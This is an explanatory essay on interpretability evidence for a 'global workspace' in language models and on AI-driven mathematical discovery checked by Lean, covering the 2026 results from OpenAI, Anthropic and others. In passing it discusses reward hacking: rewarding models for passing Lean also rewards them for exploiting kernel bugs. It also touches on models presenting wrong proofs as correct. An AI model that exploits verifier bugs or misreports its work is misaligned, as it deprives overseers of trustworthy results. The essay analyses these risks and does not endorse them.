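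In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues report that language models contain something that works in a similar way. To find it, they asked what each activation disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

which describes how a small change to the activation at that layer changes the final layer's activation, at the same place in the text or any later one. They averaged over a thousand prompts, so that J would capture what a model could say about a concept in general and not what it was about to say in one text. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activations that a few of these words can describe the J-space.

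In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, such as "halfway" and "done" as the model counted to five. Other readings indicated that the model had recognised a bug in a program or a malicious instruction hidden in search results. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it couldn't write out the steps.

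They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related words from the J-space undid most of the improvement. Together with the suppression experiment, this is good evidence that the model uses the representation. It also supports a limited form of coherence, since the model uses the same representation to report something and to reason with it.

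The basic version of the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace.

If their account is right, it may help explain why the models in Shi's experiments could name a person's new country but often couldn't use it in a later lookup. A workspace would hold information in a common form that many parts of the network can read, and a newly learned fact might not reach it. One could test this by using the lens to look for the country's name before and after Shi's repair.

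A model can also report something false. If it has wrongly learned that Dora is Carla's grandmother, "Dora" could enter the workspace as easily as "Ana" and lead to equally fluent reasoning. A reading that flags a bug is closer to a check, because it is a judgement about a text's content. It counts as correction only if it also changes what the model goes on to assert. Researchers could test this by giving a model a false step in its own reasoning, waiting for a word such as "wrong" to appear in the lens, and removing it before the model continues. If the model then no longer retracted the step, and removing unrelated words had no such effect, the judgement would have caused the correction.

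## Mathematical discovery: a generator joined to a proof checker

In the earlier experiments, researchers could check the chess moves, taxi routes and birthdays against known answers. Open problems in mathematics have no known answers, but mathematicians can check a proposed proof, and software can check it if it is written in a suitable language. The software can reject a language model's wrong proofs, so every theorem the combined system delivers is correct, even if the model is wrong most of the time.

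### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof down to the axioms. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Thomas Hales came to proof assistants because of his own work on the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. He and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but after four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that it was 99% sure of the proof, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. A formal version of the proof, finished in 2014, took about 20 years of human labour.

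Lean treats a statement as a kind of specification, called a type, and a proof as an object that meets it. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So if f proves "if P then Q" and p proves P, then f(p) proves Q, and Lean only has to confirm that p is the kind of input f accepts. Checking a whole theorem works like this:

1. A person or a model writes the statement and a proof, using shortcuts and citing known theorems.
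2. A large program, the elaborator, expands the proof into a fully explicit object.
3. A small program, the kernel, works out what that object proves and accepts it only if this is the stated theorem.
4. Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on. A gap, which authors mark with the word "sorry", appears on this list as an extra axiom.

The cited theorems usually come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 of them. If the kernel works properly, an accepted theorem follows from Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why, and whether it came from a lucky guess or a deep insight.

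### What the check leaves open

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any such claim in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. They are whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a short piece of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then

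aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

An expert can spot this mistake at a glance, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, as in the Fermat example, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it too easy to prove, such as a definition so broad that every group satisfies it.

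The fourth question has also come up in practice. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Rewarding a model for passing Lean also rewards it for exploiting such bugs. The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels written independently in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a fault.

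Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, so it would accept a valid proof of a result that had already been proved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

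### Proposing, checking and feeding back

Two systems from Google DeepMind established the basic method. FunSearch (2023) worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with coordinates 0, 1 and 2 in n dimensions without any three lying on a line. It searched for programs that build such sets:

1. A person writes a program with one missing part, a function that decides which points to add first.
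2. The language model sees a few of the best earlier versions of this function and writes a new one.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, checks the set and counts its points.
4. Valid programs enter a database with their scores, and the others go no further.
5. The process repeats with the new best versions as examples.

In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. The language model's parameters never changed, so its output improved only because better examples were added to its prompt.

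In AlphaProof (2024), a model proposed proof steps, the proof checker Lean rejected the invalid ones, and a search explored the rest. Completed proofs became training data, which let the model attempt harder problems. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though people first translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve them. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the score of a silver medallist.

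Models can now do much of that translation. In September 2026, Claude agents took eleven days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, confirmed that the proof compiled but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

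### The results of 2026

In May, OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results. OpenAI followed in September with a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalisation and checking took another 17.

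OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October, announced a far larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

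OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference matters because an audit by the same model would be an example of self-correction.

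Three withdrawals amount to less than 1% of the manuscripts without Lean proofs, but few people had read these manuscripts, so the share with serious errors could be higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. Some are very hard to read. One mathematician's colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected the paper on one of his favourite problems.

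The Lean files have a different weakness, which is that some of them don't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found this problem in about 38 of them, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" might easily assume that it did.

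Even a complete formal proof can differ from the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the paper it accompanies. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel has checked the proof in the code but not the one in the paper.

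#### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked result came from Anthropic. On 20 November, its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers have real part 1/2, apart from some easily described ones. Alpöge published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

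A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have misstated it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent kernels accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have formal proofs that they can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on and found no errors.

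Mathematicians can be nearly certain that the theorem is true, but almost nobody understands the proof yet. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

#### A valid proof of something else

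OpenAI's Yang–Mills result shows how much depends on the statement being proved. Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that it exists as rigorous mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved existence. A committee of five physicists that had received the proof from OpenAI later released the proof's Lean code.

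Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the code proves only "weak existence". The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this as a solution to the existence part unless one also proves properties such as the mass gap. Woit is a fierce critic of OpenAI's conduct here, but this objection rests on the published wording of the problem and would hold even if the proof were flawless. The kernel can't settle the matter because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and the dispute is over whether that statement matches what the prize committee wanted.

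The table gives the position of five results in late November 2026.

| Result | What software had checked | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes, one case | A formal proof | Whether the written proof is also correct |
| Lech's conjecture | A corollary | The main theorem |
| Hodge conjecture, a special case | No completed check reported | Whether the proof is correct |
| Yang–Mills existence | A formal proof of weak existence | The existence that the prize problem asks for |
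| Riemann Hypothesis | The full theorem, with several kernels | A readable explanation |

According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone yet understood the Hodge proof. The result was still useful to him because it let him avoid some technical complications in his own research.

### Checkers that read ordinary proofs

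Mathematicians still write most proofs in prose, which Lean can't check but DeepSeekMath-V2's trained checker can. Shao and colleagues report that adding a second model to check whether the reported flaws are real raised the average quality of the checker's criticisms, as rated by a model, from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, without making its scores for the proofs less accurate.

The second model also made human marking unnecessary in the last two rounds of training. The checker examined each new proof many times, and the second model reviewed every reported flaw. A proof with enough confirmed flaws got a low mark, and a proof with none counted as correct. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students, the finished system scored 118 out of 120.

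For its hardest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it ran out of rounds. Repeating a check doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the checker always misses. Barring bugs, Lean catches every error of logic, so one check is enough.

Results on open problems are much less impressive. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The system's own checker, which also worked in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Human experts graded 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 that were technically correct, only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

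More than two-thirds of the graded answers that passed the learned checker were wrong, whereas nobody has reported a false theorem among the 2026 results that Lean accepted. This comparison somewhat understates the learned checker's accuracy, because correct answers to open problems are rare, and even a fairly accurate checker can then pass more wrong answers than correct ones. Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs, but not necessarily the other 50, because a model that misreads a question can formalise the misreading and prove it.

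A learned checker can also reject correct results. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October release, it labelled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof or an expert's verdict on that result, we can't know whether the model was right.

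### Does the model only propose?

One reading of this evidence is that the outside checker supplies the reliability and the model merely proposes. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a probability p of being correct, and the model makes N independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A model that succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts. If a company publishes only what Lean accepts, such a model can produce the same list of theorems as one that succeeds on the first attempt. FunSearch fits this description well, since its search software kept the rare improvements and discarded everything else.

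The other reading is that proposals this good require internal representations of the mathematics. The same formula gives this some support, because a checker can't make up for a p close to zero. If a proof has 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it, the model has to get each step right about 96.6% of the time for p to reach even 0.001. Choosing at random among ten options per step would give a p of 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is far too small to overcome with more computing.

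Checking each step as it is generated, as AlphaProof did, makes the task easier but still hard. Lean can reject an invalid step immediately, but it can't determine whether a valid one helps complete the proof. At any point in a proof there are countless valid steps, nearly all of them useless, and these systems rely mostly on the trained network to pick out the promising ones.

The two readings are therefore less opposed than they seem. The model has to produce valid proofs for there to be anything to publish, and the checker ensures that the published theorems are true. But a high p doesn't prove that the model represents the mathematics, just as a long run of valid strings doesn't prove that an ideal generator has identified the language. The model might have learned only which steps usually follow which in existing proofs. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof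 in large part a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created.

#### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful figure would be the share of proposals that are correct before any check, but it is mostly unreported. OpenAI's 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems suggest a success rate of around 9%, but the company published only what it considered significant enough, and a group can contain more than one result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a cleaner figure for a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved 2 of 68 open problems (3%) within a fixed budget.

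Both figures count problems solved, not proposals that were correct. A model that submitted two correct proofs and reported that it could not solve the other 66 problems would score the same 3% as one that presented 68 proofs as correct when 66 were wrong. The first model would need a checker far less. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failed proofs, and how often the model judged them to be correct, would be even more informative.

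A better trial would fix the problems in advance and publish every attempt. First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from early 2026, came close to this. The people who posed the problems had already solved them, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. But the proofs were informal, so experts had to judge them.

The October manuscripts without Lean proofs offer another chance to test how reliable the model was without Lean. OpenAI says it will add more formalisations and keep earlier versions public. If nearly all the remaining proofs pass without substantial changes, the model, together with whatever internal checks OpenAI ran, was already reliable before Lean was involved. If many fail, much of the reliability of the formalised results came from Lean. The count would have to include proofs that nobody managed to formalise,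 since the easiest ones will probably be formalised first.

These counts would not show what is inside the model. To investigate that, researchers could take a theorem the model can prove and remove an assumption so that the theorem becomes false. A model that keeps track of where the proof uses the assumption should stop at that step, while one that follows familiar patterns might write much the same proof again. Lean could identify the first invalid step. Researchers with access to the activations could also repeat the Othello experiment by changing the encoded assumption in the middle of a proof, leaving the text alone, and checking whether the next steps change to match. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's model because OpenAI hasn't released it.
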